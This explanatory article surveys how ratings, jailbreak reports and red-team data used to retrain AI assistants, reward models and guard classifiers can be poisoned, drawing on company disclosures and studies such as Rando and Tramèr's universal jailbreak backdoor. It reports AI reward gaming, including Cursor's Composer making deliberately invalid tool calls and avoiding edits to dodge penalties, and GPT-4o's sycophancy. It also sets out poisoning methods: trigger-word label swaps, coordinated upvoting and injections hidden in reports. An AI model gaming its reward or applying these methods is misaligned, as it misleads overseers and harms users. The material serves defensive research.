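# Poisoning of the feedback and attack reports used to retrain AI models

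## How ratings, attack reports and red-team data become training data

Companies keep retraining their AI assistants, and the filters around them, partly on data from outsiders: users who rate answers, people who find ways past the safety measures, and crowdworkers paid to make a model misbehave. Anyone who can submit data through one of these channels can try to corrupt what the next model learns, which security researchers call data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The taxonomy lists training on human feedback among the exposed stages, because developers may deliberately gather that data from many people.

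Outsiders' data can reach three models. The first is the assistant that users talk to, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The second is a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Together, these two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The third is a guard classifier, which labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe and can block them.

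### A thumbs-up

When a business user of Claude clicks thumbs-up under an answer, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* It removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs before using the conversation, and may train models on it. Anthropic handles feedback from consumer accounts in much the same way. The stored record therefore includes whatever the user typed or pasted into the chat, as well as the rating.

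Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, distinguish two ways to train an assistant on users' votes. Some methods first fit a reward model to people's reactions, while others train the assistant on the reactions directly. With direct training on likes and dislikes, each update raises the probability of answers that users liked and lowers the probability of those they disliked.

In both cases the user chooses the prompt and the vote but cannot write the answer, so an attacker has to get the model to produce a falsehood before upvoting it. Hillel and colleagues base their description of the attacker on this constraint.

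### An attack report

When somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the assistant to do what its safety training forbids, the developer may learn of it from the finder or from monitoring that catches the conversation afterwards. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. An attacker may therefore not need to file a report, because a flagged conversation can also become training data.

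*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which a language model writes many variants of a new attack, and the developer retrains the guard classifier on them together with harmless queries. This changes which requests reach the assistant without changing the assistant itself.

The person who submits a report controls little of this process. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can change only the wording of the submitted jailbreak. A judge model first checks that the submission is still harmful and still pursues its original goal, and every variant then enters training with the label "unsafe". The harmless queries come from other sources. But turning one report into several training examples, which helps the defender generalise from a rare attack, also multiplies the sender's influence.

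### A red-teamer's prompt

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this with 324 crowdworkers in the United States. At each turn of a conversation, the worker wrote a message, saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers treated the chosen answer as the one to avoid. They trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on these pairs, then trained the assistant to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

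A false choice does its damage in the reward model first. That model gives each answer a score $r$, and in the form that Rando and Tramèr (2023) use in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, training lowers the following quantity for each pair:

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}}$$

Here "chosen" means the answer recorded as the better one. If its score already leads by two points, the quantity is about 0.13 and the update changes the reward model little. If a dishonest worker has swapped the two answers, the "chosen" one trails by two points, the quantity is about 2.13, and the update pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer. A swapped label therefore has the most effect on pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly by the widest margin.

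A red-teamer's prompt can be used in training twice. Rando and Tramèr assume, following Anthropic's published set-up, that the developer reuses red-teamers' prompts when it trains the assistant. At that stage, the reward model, not the red-teamer, scores the new answers.

Attack data can also end up at another company. Anthropic published 38,961 of these attacks, and Meta used the data to build a guard classifier. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) kept only the first human message of each conversation and discarded the original answers. One of Meta's own models wrote new answers, and Meta's in-house red team labelled the prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, producing a dataset of 13,997 examples. A dishonest crowdworker could have put text into that dataset but did not assign any of its labels.

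### Who controls what

The table sets out these arrangements, with the two uses of red-team data in separate rows.

| Channel | Who chooses the prompt | Who produces the answer | Who sets the label | Who could check it | Which model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's rating | The user | The assistant | The user | The developer, before training | The assistant, directly or through a reward model |
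| Attack report | The attacker or reporter; a language model then writes variants | Nobody, where the filter reads only requests | The developer's pipeline, always "unsafe" | A judge model for the report; the developer for the variants | The guard classifier |
| Red-team data, Anthropic 2022 | The crowdworker | The assistant, two answers at a time | The same crowdworker | Researchers, or a second worker | The reward model, then the assistant |
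| Red-team prompts, reused for Llama Guard | The crowdworker | Meta's model | Meta's in-house red team | The same in-house team | The guard classifier |

Users who rate answers and Anthropic's crowdworkers control both the prompt and the label. Someone who sends an attack report controls only one of these. Nobody outside the company writes the answers, so an experiment that lets its attacker write them gives that attacker more access than any of these channels does.

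Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, vetted Anthropic's crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing. They did not filter workers by the quality of their labels, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that a malicious worker would control only one of the two.

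The work was also unevenly spread. In the red-team data of Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of some 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, an average of 1.6% of the dataset each. Bai and colleagues, who also collected ordinary helpfulness conversations, found when they reviewed their workforce that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data so far, an average of 4% each. One busy worker could therefore have supplied a few percent of either dataset without conspiring with others.

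### Poisoning, backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with training data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. An outsider who submits ratings, reports or red-team prompts can tamper only with the data.

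It is useful to distinguish attacks by when they take effect. A jailbreak works on a finished model. For example, a user can get the assistant to answer a forbidden request by putting it in a short story. Prompt injection also works on a finished model, but through text inside the material the model is processing. An assistant summarising an email might obey an instruction in it to forward the whole inbox. (Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and use "prompt injection" also for users who override a developer's instructions themselves.) Neither attack alters the model, so the next user gets the same assistant.

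Data poisoning changes how a model behaves for other people. For example, a group of users has poisoned a model if they upvote every answer that calls a certain sunscreen toxic and the next version repeats the claim to strangers. A backdoor is a type of poisoning in which the planted behaviour stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. A backdoored assistant might refuse dangerous requests unless they contain a particular unusual word. The trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing.

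An attacker can also chain these techniques. In the attack that Huang and colleagues study, the reported jailbreak contains a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. If the injection works, that model writes the training examples the attacker wants, and the guard classifier is trained on them.

### Reading a filter's error rates

A guard classifier's false positive rate is the share of safe inputs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of unsafe inputs it passes. If a classifier receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks, and it blocks 20 of the harmless requests and misses 5 of the attacks, its false positive rate is 0.2% and its false negative rate is 5%. It still produces four times as many false positives as false negatives, because harmless requests are so much more common.

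*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a production-grade guard system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, during a month-long trial on real Claude traffic that began in December 2025. This is not strictly a false positive rate, since some of the refused requests may have been real attacks.

An overall false positive rate can hide a severe failure on one topic. Suppose that questions about molecular biology make up 0.1% of the harmless traffic in the example above. If a poisoned filter starts to block all of them, the overall rate rises only from 0.2% to about 0.3%. Huang and colleagues likewise argue that a provider is less likely to notice an attack with a narrower target.

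A filter's false-positive rate and its rate of missed attacks are also connected. A filter typically computes a score for each input and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. If poisoning increases false positives, the developer can raise the threshold to remove them, but the filter will then miss more attacks.

### Why harmful content is no sign of sabotage

Rando and Tramèr explain why developers cannot protect red-team data from poisoning by discarding whatever looks hostile. Developers collect harmful prompts on purpose, to train the assistant not to give harmful answers, so they can't tell from a harmful prompt whether the person who wrote it was honest.

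Attack reports are an even harder case. The judge model rejects submissions that are not harmful, so the accepted ones all contain hostile text. Ratings have the opposite problem, because most of what users rate is innocuous and poison can be too. One of the falsehoods that Hillel and colleagues inject concerns an invented animal, which a filter for harmful content is not designed to catch.

Strange labels are also weak evidence of poisoning, because honest raters often disagree. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If a saboteur supplied 1% of such comparisons and reversed every choice an honest worker would have made, average agreement would fall from 63% to about 62.7%, which would be very hard to tell from ordinary noise.

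A developer can still look for other signs, such as one account that keeps rewarding the same unlikely claim, but this requires knowing who sent each piece of feedback. Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it, so it would have to run this check before removing the IDs or group the records some other way.

### Honest bias and reward hacking

Feedback can make a model worse even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI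 began to withdraw the update four days after the release started. The episode is good evidence that public ratings can help shift a deployed model's behaviour. It doesn't show whether a few people could cause such a shift on purpose, because the bias came from a very large number of sincere votes.

Paid workers also make honest mistakes. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful, but the workers still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

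Reward hacking can happen even when no votes are faulty. The reward model only approximates what people want, and if the assistant is trained hard enough against it, the assistant drifts towards answers that exploit the model's errors. Bai and colleagues showed this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one model and used the other to score it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the assistant higher than the independent one did.

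Sabotage, users' preference for flattery, and reward hacking can look alike from outside, because in each case the assistant is rewarded for saying something false or servile. But they need different remedies. Banning a saboteur's account does not change the ratings of the many users who like flattery, and a clean dataset does not prevent reward hacking.

### What an attacker may want

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, such as denying service to others, manipulating a system's output, or getting around restrictions on misuse. These goals take four forms in the channels described above.

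- Planting a backdoor in the assistant. Anyone who knows the trigger can then get harmful answers from a model that behaves well in ordinary safety tests. Red-team work suits this aim, because the same person writes the prompt and sets the label.
- Spreading a false claim, or a bad habit. Hillel and colleagues tested invented facts, fake financial news and insecure programming code. The victims are other users, who ask an ordinary question and have no part in the attack.
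- Making a filter block harmless requests. The attacker may want a filter so trigger-happy that the developer has to loosen or withdraw it. A narrower version goes after one subject or one name. Huang and colleagues give the example of a competitor's name, so that ordinary questions about that company go unanswered.
- Making a filter miss attacks. Through attack reports this looks close to impossible at first, since every example that descends from the attacker's submission carries the label "unsafe", and the attacker wants the filter to learn that something unsafe is safe. Huang and colleagues nonetheless found a way to do it.

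## What companies disclose about training on feedback and attack reports

An outsider can poison a model only if its developer trains on what outsiders send. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all say they may do this. They publish far less about how much weight they give this material or what they check before using it. The best evidence of deployed systems' exposure therefore comes from a few documents in which a company describes an actual training run or retraining pipeline.

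### What the data policies allow

ChatGPT users can tell OpenAI not to train on their conversations. If they later rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on that entire conversation, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, which developers can do by giving feedback in the Playground, a tool for trying out its models.

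When a user submits a rating, Google can collect more than one of their conversations. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers users who have switched off "Keep Activity", the setting under which Google saves chats and trains on them. If such a user sends feedback, Google also collects the user's chats from the previous 24 hours, including any files in them, and may use all of it to develop its machine-learning technology. Google lists detecting unsafe requests as one use, so a rating might shape a filter as well as the assistant.

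The text attached to a rating matters to an attacker because a thumbs-up carries only one bit of information, while the conversation around it can run to thousands of words, many of them written by the attacker.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy still allowed it to store an entire conversation that a user had rated, according to ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation*. Anthropic says it does not combine feedback with the user's other conversations.

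Meta's disclosure is the vaguest of the four. Meta says in a statement about its training data that it keeps adding people's interactions with its AI features to its datasets, and that labels on the data may include "human ratings". It does not say whether the raters are users or paid staff.

| Company | What may come with a rating | What happens to the sender's identity | Checks the company describes |
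|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The entire conversation, even after an opt-out | OpenAI reduces the personal information in its training sets | None aimed at manipulated ratings |
| Google | The last 24 hours of chats, even with Keep Activity off | Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account | Trained teams review feedback for the problems that users raise |
| Anthropic | The entire conversation | Anthropic removes the user ID before using the feedback | None aimed at manipulated ratings |
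| Meta | Not stated | Meta de-identifies some data | Meta removes duplicates and low-quality content |

Google describes the most human involvement. Its reviewers read a sample of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses in training. Here the training signal comes from the reviewer, and a reviewer who checks facts could catch a falsehood that a user had praised. Google's separate feedback teams deal with problems that users report, but a saboteur who upvotes a false answer doesn't report a problem.

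Meta's removal of duplicates would catch someone who submitted the same poisoned conversation a hundred times, but would probably miss a hundred conversations that made the same false claim in different words.

The gaps in the table are weak evidence that the companies don't check for abuse. Companies have good reason to keep such checks private, since attackers would read any description of them. But the gaps do mean that outsiders can't judge from these policies how hard it would be to get a dishonest rating into a training set.

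### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an example of a production model trained partly on users' votes. OpenAI trains its assistant with several reward signals at once, and how it weights them shapes the model's behavior. For this update, OpenAI considered changes to its use of feedback, the model's memory of past chats and the freshness of its data, and each had looked beneficial when tested individually.

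OpenAI ran the new model through four kinds of checks before release, and none of them stopped it:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on releases.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly.
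- A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that people liked it.

The A/B tests measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of vote that supplied the new reward signal. If a model has learned to win votes by flattering people, a test that counts votes will tend to reward it again. This weakness matters for poisoning too. OpenAI put the favourable test results ahead of the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

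The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Three days is quick, but this fault was easy to notice because it affected so many kinds of conversation. Most attackers would want something less conspicuous. If a poisoned model repeated one false claim about one medicine, only people who asked about that medicine would see it, and many of them wouldn't recognise it as false.

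OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and promising to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could comment on a model before release. These measures address sincere votes that add up to a bad result. OpenAI doesn't discuss coordinated voting or say how many votes it used and how much weight it gave them, so readers can't estimate from its account how many false votes would have changed the model.

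### Cursor's training loop

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, discloses much more about how it turns users' reactions into training. It started with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor records which of its suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

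$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

The formula can also be used to estimate what dishonest users could do. Suppose honest programmers accept some insecure suggestion 20% of the time. Its expected reward is −0.05, so the model learns to withhold it. Now suppose that colluding accounts make 10% of the decisions on this suggestion and always accept. The acceptance rate rises to 28%, the expected reward becomes +0.03, and the model learns to show it. Very few attackers could produce 10% of Tab's total traffic, but a few busy accounts might make 10% of the decisions on a suggestion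 that comes up only with an obscure software library. The attack would then depend on the model learning to treat that case separately, which it may not do. This is only arithmetic on a simplified reward, and Cursor reports no such attack.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop at Cursor for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for the user. Cursor's editor records how people respond to the current version of the model. The company converts billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these interactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new version through tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant regression. One cycle takes about five hours.

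The reactions come from ordinary work, so users don't need to click on a rating. In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. To influence signals like these, an attacker would have to imitate a working session. That takes more effort than clicking thumbs-up, but the session would look much like any other.

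Cursor found two cases in which Composer gamed its reward. In one, Composer exploited how Cursor handled tool calls, which it often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at the task and thereby avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

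In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

The broken tool calls show that cleaning feedback before training on it can have side effects. Discarding malformed records taught the model to avoid penalties by producing them. A rule that discards suspicious feedback could also do harm if an attacker learned how to get honest people's complaints discarded.

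Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking harder to get away with than training in simulations. A simulation records a higher score when a model cheats, whereas people trying to finish their work notice the cheating, and each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is persuasive for users who want working code, but it fails for a user who wants to teach the model something bad, a case Jackson and colleagues don't consider.

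OpenAI recognised the sycophancy only after about two days of public use. In that time, Cursor could have released nine or ten further versions, each trained on reactions to the one before, but it can also replace a bad version within hours. Cursor's reward is noisy enough that it needs large batches of data to make progress, which reduces any one person's influence. Cursor is exploring a plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work, which would weaken this protection because each version would learn from fewer people.

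### Retraining Anthropic's filters on new jailbreaks

Anthropic has published figures for the other main channel, attack reports, in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The report covers the guard classifiers Anthropic introduced to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions about one of these kinds of weapon, with more for better ones. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and runs slower, more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards.

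Anthropic can use the method of Peng and colleagues to fix a weakness in its filters. It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which 405 invited red-teamers attacked the filters. Anthropic generated variants of the earlier half of the prompts and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into service could take days.

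This is strong evidence that the method works on honest reports. Splitting the prompts by time is fairer than splitting them randomly, because the classifier has to stop attacks that came after the ones it was trained on. But both halves came from the same exercise, so some later attacks may have been reworkings of earlier ones. The red-teamers were trying to get past the filter, and none were trying to corrupt its next version.

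However, the retrained classifier blocked more of the harmless biology questions in GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Its false positive rate on them rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought this was probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology, and expected training on more harmless biology examples to help.

An attacker who wanted the filter to block legitimate science would also raise this number. A developer who expects some increase after each repair might therefore mistake a malicious increase for an ordinary side effect.

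Getting a report accepted through the bounty would take a lot of work. In a public challenge with an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work. A saboteur would need similar skill before Anthropic looked at the submission, though the company would pay for an accepted report.

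In announcing the safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it could train new classifiers on synthetic jailbreaks resembling "those we discovered", and it listed monitoring and threat intelligence alongside the bounty as ways of finding them. An attacker might therefore be able to get a jailbreak into this process by posting it on a forum, which may be easier than going through the bounty. Anthropic doesn't say whether it treats jailbreaks found through monitoring or threat intelligence differently from bounty submissions.

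The report also describes no check for reports that conceal an attack on the retraining itself. Such checks may exist, because the public version leaves out sensitive material. They would have to be quick, because the safety case depends on fast repairs. Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available for no more than one day in every five to ten, partly because it could fix them quickly.

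The bounty and the rapid-response options were still in place a year later, when Anthropic listed both among its protections against biological and chemical misuse in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

### Reported prompt injections at Google and OpenAI

Google trains its defences against prompt injection on attacks that outsiders find. In June 2025 it was rolling out classifiers that check emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini uses them. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the company built these classifiers from a catalogue of vulnerabilities and adversarial data assembled with outside researchers through its bug bounty, the AI Vulnerability Reward Program.

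*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes Google's process as of April 2026. Google learns of new attacks through human and automated red-teaming, its bounty programme, and public sources such as blogs and social media. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team. A system called Simula then generates variants, which Google uses to retrain its detectors, refine the instructions it gives its language-model defences, and make Gemini better at ignoring injected commands.

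This is the fullest account any of these companies gives of how it vets attack reports. Reproducing each attack weeds out false reports and attacks that don't work, and removing duplicates limits how far one person can flood the catalogue. But a working attack that also carried an injection of the kind Huang and colleagues study would pass both steps unless an analyst noticed the extra text. Gavish doesn't say whether anyone looks for such text, and describes the system as a foundation for "fully automated model refresh", which would give people fewer chances to notice it.

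Google holds back part of the synthetic data to test the retrained detectors. This is normal practice and shows whether a detector has learned more than the exact examples it saw. It is less useful against poisoning because the training and test examples come from the same catalogue. If Simula produced corrupted variants of one report, some could end up in each set, and a detector that learned the errors would score well because the test contains them too.

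Google can respond to urgent threats without retraining a model by changing fixed rules, for example to block a text pattern or require the user to confirm an action. Gavish notes that this is faster than updating a model. Rules are also harder to poison, since a person can read a rule and see what it will block.

OpenAI has moved towards generating the attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this work for Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections that work on the browser agent, then trained the agent to resist them. By the time of publication, it had sent one such update to all Atlas users. When OpenAI sees outside adversaries using a technique, it can also imitate the technique and train against the imitations.

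An outsider has less influence over a defence trained on imitations of an attack than over one trained on the original text, because the outsider supplies the idea but not the wording. How much less depends on who or what writes the imitations. If a language model reads the original attack and writes new ones, the attacker can try to manipulate that model like any other variant generator. OpenAI doesn't describe how the imitations are written.

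By July 2026, OpenAI had trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company writes that human red-teamers produce valuable examples but can't supply enough of them, or enough variety, to train a robust model. During GPT-Red's training, the defending models earned reward both for resisting an attack and for completing their assigned task, so a defender that refused everything would have done badly.

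OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 Sol version failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities and no increase in needless refusals. The failure rate may be higher for other kinds of attacks, because the test attacks came from the same model as the training attacks.

Training models on attacks it generates itself makes OpenAI less dependent on outsiders' reports, and so less exposed to dishonest ones. Dishonest reports could still get into the training data, because OpenAI still plans to use human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red. The company gives no figures for how much of its training data comes from each source.

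### Contests and paid workers

Bounties and contests are an obvious source of training data for detectors because they attract many people who are good at breaking models. Google's bounty is the clearest example. Google also holds live hacking events where invited researchers try out features before release. Gavish describes these events as part of the same programme that feeds the vulnerability catalogue.

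Other companies report using such material mainly for measurement. Anthropic tested a new version of its classifiers on successful attacks from its bug bounty and blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an older version. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 prompt-injection challenge to compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans found one in 13%.

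A dishonest entry does less direct harm in a test set than in a training set because no model learns from it, but it can still mislead the developer about which version is safer. Test data can also easily become training data. For example, the 16,000 prompts in Anthropic's rapid-response test came from an exercise meant to measure how robust its filters were, and Anthropic later trained an experimental classifier on variants of half of them.

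Anthropic also hires people through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Its crowdworkers did the same kinds of work in 2022. The company's summary of the training data lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It doesn't mention users' ratings, although "private datasets" could include them.

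Anthropic requires the platforms to pay fairly and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. In the same passage, it does not say how it checks the workers' choices, or whether the person who writes an adversarial prompt still decides which answer is worse. In 2022, its researchers reported the spot checks they made and the share of the data that came from their busiest workers.

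## Experiments with dishonest annotators

An annotator who writes the prompt and also picks the better answer controls two of the three parts of a training example. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr tested what a dishonest annotator could do with that control. Their attacker wants to plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, a secret word that makes the finished assistant comply with any harmful request that contains it. The idea was new, because earlier backdoors in language models had specific targets, such as making a model write negatively about one named person or company. A universal backdoor would let anyone who knew the word use the assistant as if it had no safety training, while the assistant would remain careful with everyone else.

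### The attack and the set-up

Like the honest annotators, the attacker writes prompts that draw out harmful answers. But the attacker adds the trigger to the end of each prompt and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. If the attack works, the reward model learns to score harmful answers high when the trigger is present and low otherwise. The assistant then learns to give harmful answers whenever the trigger appears.

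Collecting new preference data would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr edited Anthropic's published harmlessness data, which contains about 42,500 comparisons from crowdworkers' red-teaming. They took a random sample of these comparisons, appended the trigger to each prompt, and swapped the labels on the two answers.

Rando and Tramèr used the 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 13-billion-parameter (13B) versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Training had three stages, and the poisoned examples went into all of them. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the answers marked as better. Rando and Tramèr then built a reward model from the fine-tuned model. Finally, they trained the assistant against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

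### How a swapped label reverses the training signal

The quantity that reward-model training lowers depends only on the margin $m=r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}$, the lead of the answer marked as better. Its slope shows how hard each example pushes the two scores apart:

$$\frac{d}{dm}\log(1+e^{-m})=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

In the earlier example, the reward model scores the harmless answer two points higher than the other. With an honest label, $m=2$ and the slope is −0.12, so training widens the gap slightly. With a swapped label, $m=-2$ and the slope is −0.88, so training pushes to narrow the gap, about seven times as hard.

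Without a trigger, the honest labels would still outweigh the false ones. If one label in 200 is false, 199 honest pushes of 0.12 add up to about 24, against a single push of 0.88. But only the attacker's prompts contain the trigger, so even if the attacker supplies just 0.5% of all the data, there are no honest examples with the trigger to offset the false ones.

### What happened to the reward model

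Rando and Tramèr measured accuracy as the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which the reward model scored the harmless answer higher. The table gives their results in percent.

| Share of data poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
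| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) cut the 7B model's accuracy when the trigger was present from 73.3% to 42.5%. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary data would have seen nothing wrong.

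Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so at 42.5% the reward model favoured the harmful answer more often than not. The clean model already gets about 27% of pairs wrong, and reversing all its judgements would make those pairs come out right, so about 27% is the lowest accuracy an attacker could realistically achieve. By that standard, poisoning 212 conversations reversed roughly two thirds of the judgements, and 10% poisoning reversed nearly all of them.

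*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) supports this with an independent test of the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released with 10% poisoning. Adding the trigger reversed the model's ranking on 92.5% of 1,580 pairs that it had ranked correctly without the trigger.

The attacker did not need a special trigger, since six other triggers, one of them a single token long, worked about as well. Choosing the conversations carefully did not clearly help either. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, poisoning only the most harmful conversations left accuracy at 49.1%, and poisoning only conversations about murder left it at 54.4%, so both did less damage than random selection. At 3%, both did more damage than random selection.

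### Why the backdoor seldom reached the assistant

Rando and Tramèr tested the finished assistants on 224 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned about 5% of the data, ten times the share that broke the reward model. This held for both model sizes, and the effect was stronger at 10%.

The difference comes from how PPO works. The assistant writes an answer $x$ to a prompt $p$, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the assistant to raise the following quantity on average:

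$$r(p,x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

The second term measures how far the assistant $\pi$ has moved from its supervised fine-tuned version, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. PPO can therefore reward a harmful answer only if the assistant happens to write one. The attacker cannot write that answer for the assistant and can no longer label anything.

If an assistant gives a harmful answer to 2% of the prompts with the trigger, and there are 212 such prompts, the poisoned reward model can reward about four harmful answers in one pass through the data. At 5% poisoning, there are about 2,100 such prompts and about 43 harmful answers. A higher share of poisoned data also makes the reward model more confident in its wrong judgments, so it gives each of those answers a higher reward.

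Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because honest annotators disagree so often. This explanation fits their results poorly, because the labels enter through the reward model, which was the easiest part to corrupt.

Rando and Tramèr also tried supervised fine-tuning alone, with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned. The backdoor in these 7B models did not extend to unseen prompts and topics. Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy particular answers to particular prompts, whereas a reward model can reward harmful answers that appear nowhere in the data. They concluded that the reinforcement learning stage made the backdoor universal. Later experiments, described below, show that fine-tuning can teach a model more than to copy particular answers.

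Either of two changes let the attack succeed with 3% poisoning. The first was to run PPO over the data twice. The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though poisoned prompts were used more often in total (two passes at 3% amount to 6%). Rando and Tramèr took this to mean that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples seen. Later scaling experiments address this question directly. The second change was to poison only conversations about murder. That backdoor worked well for requests about murder but carried over only partly to other harmful topics.

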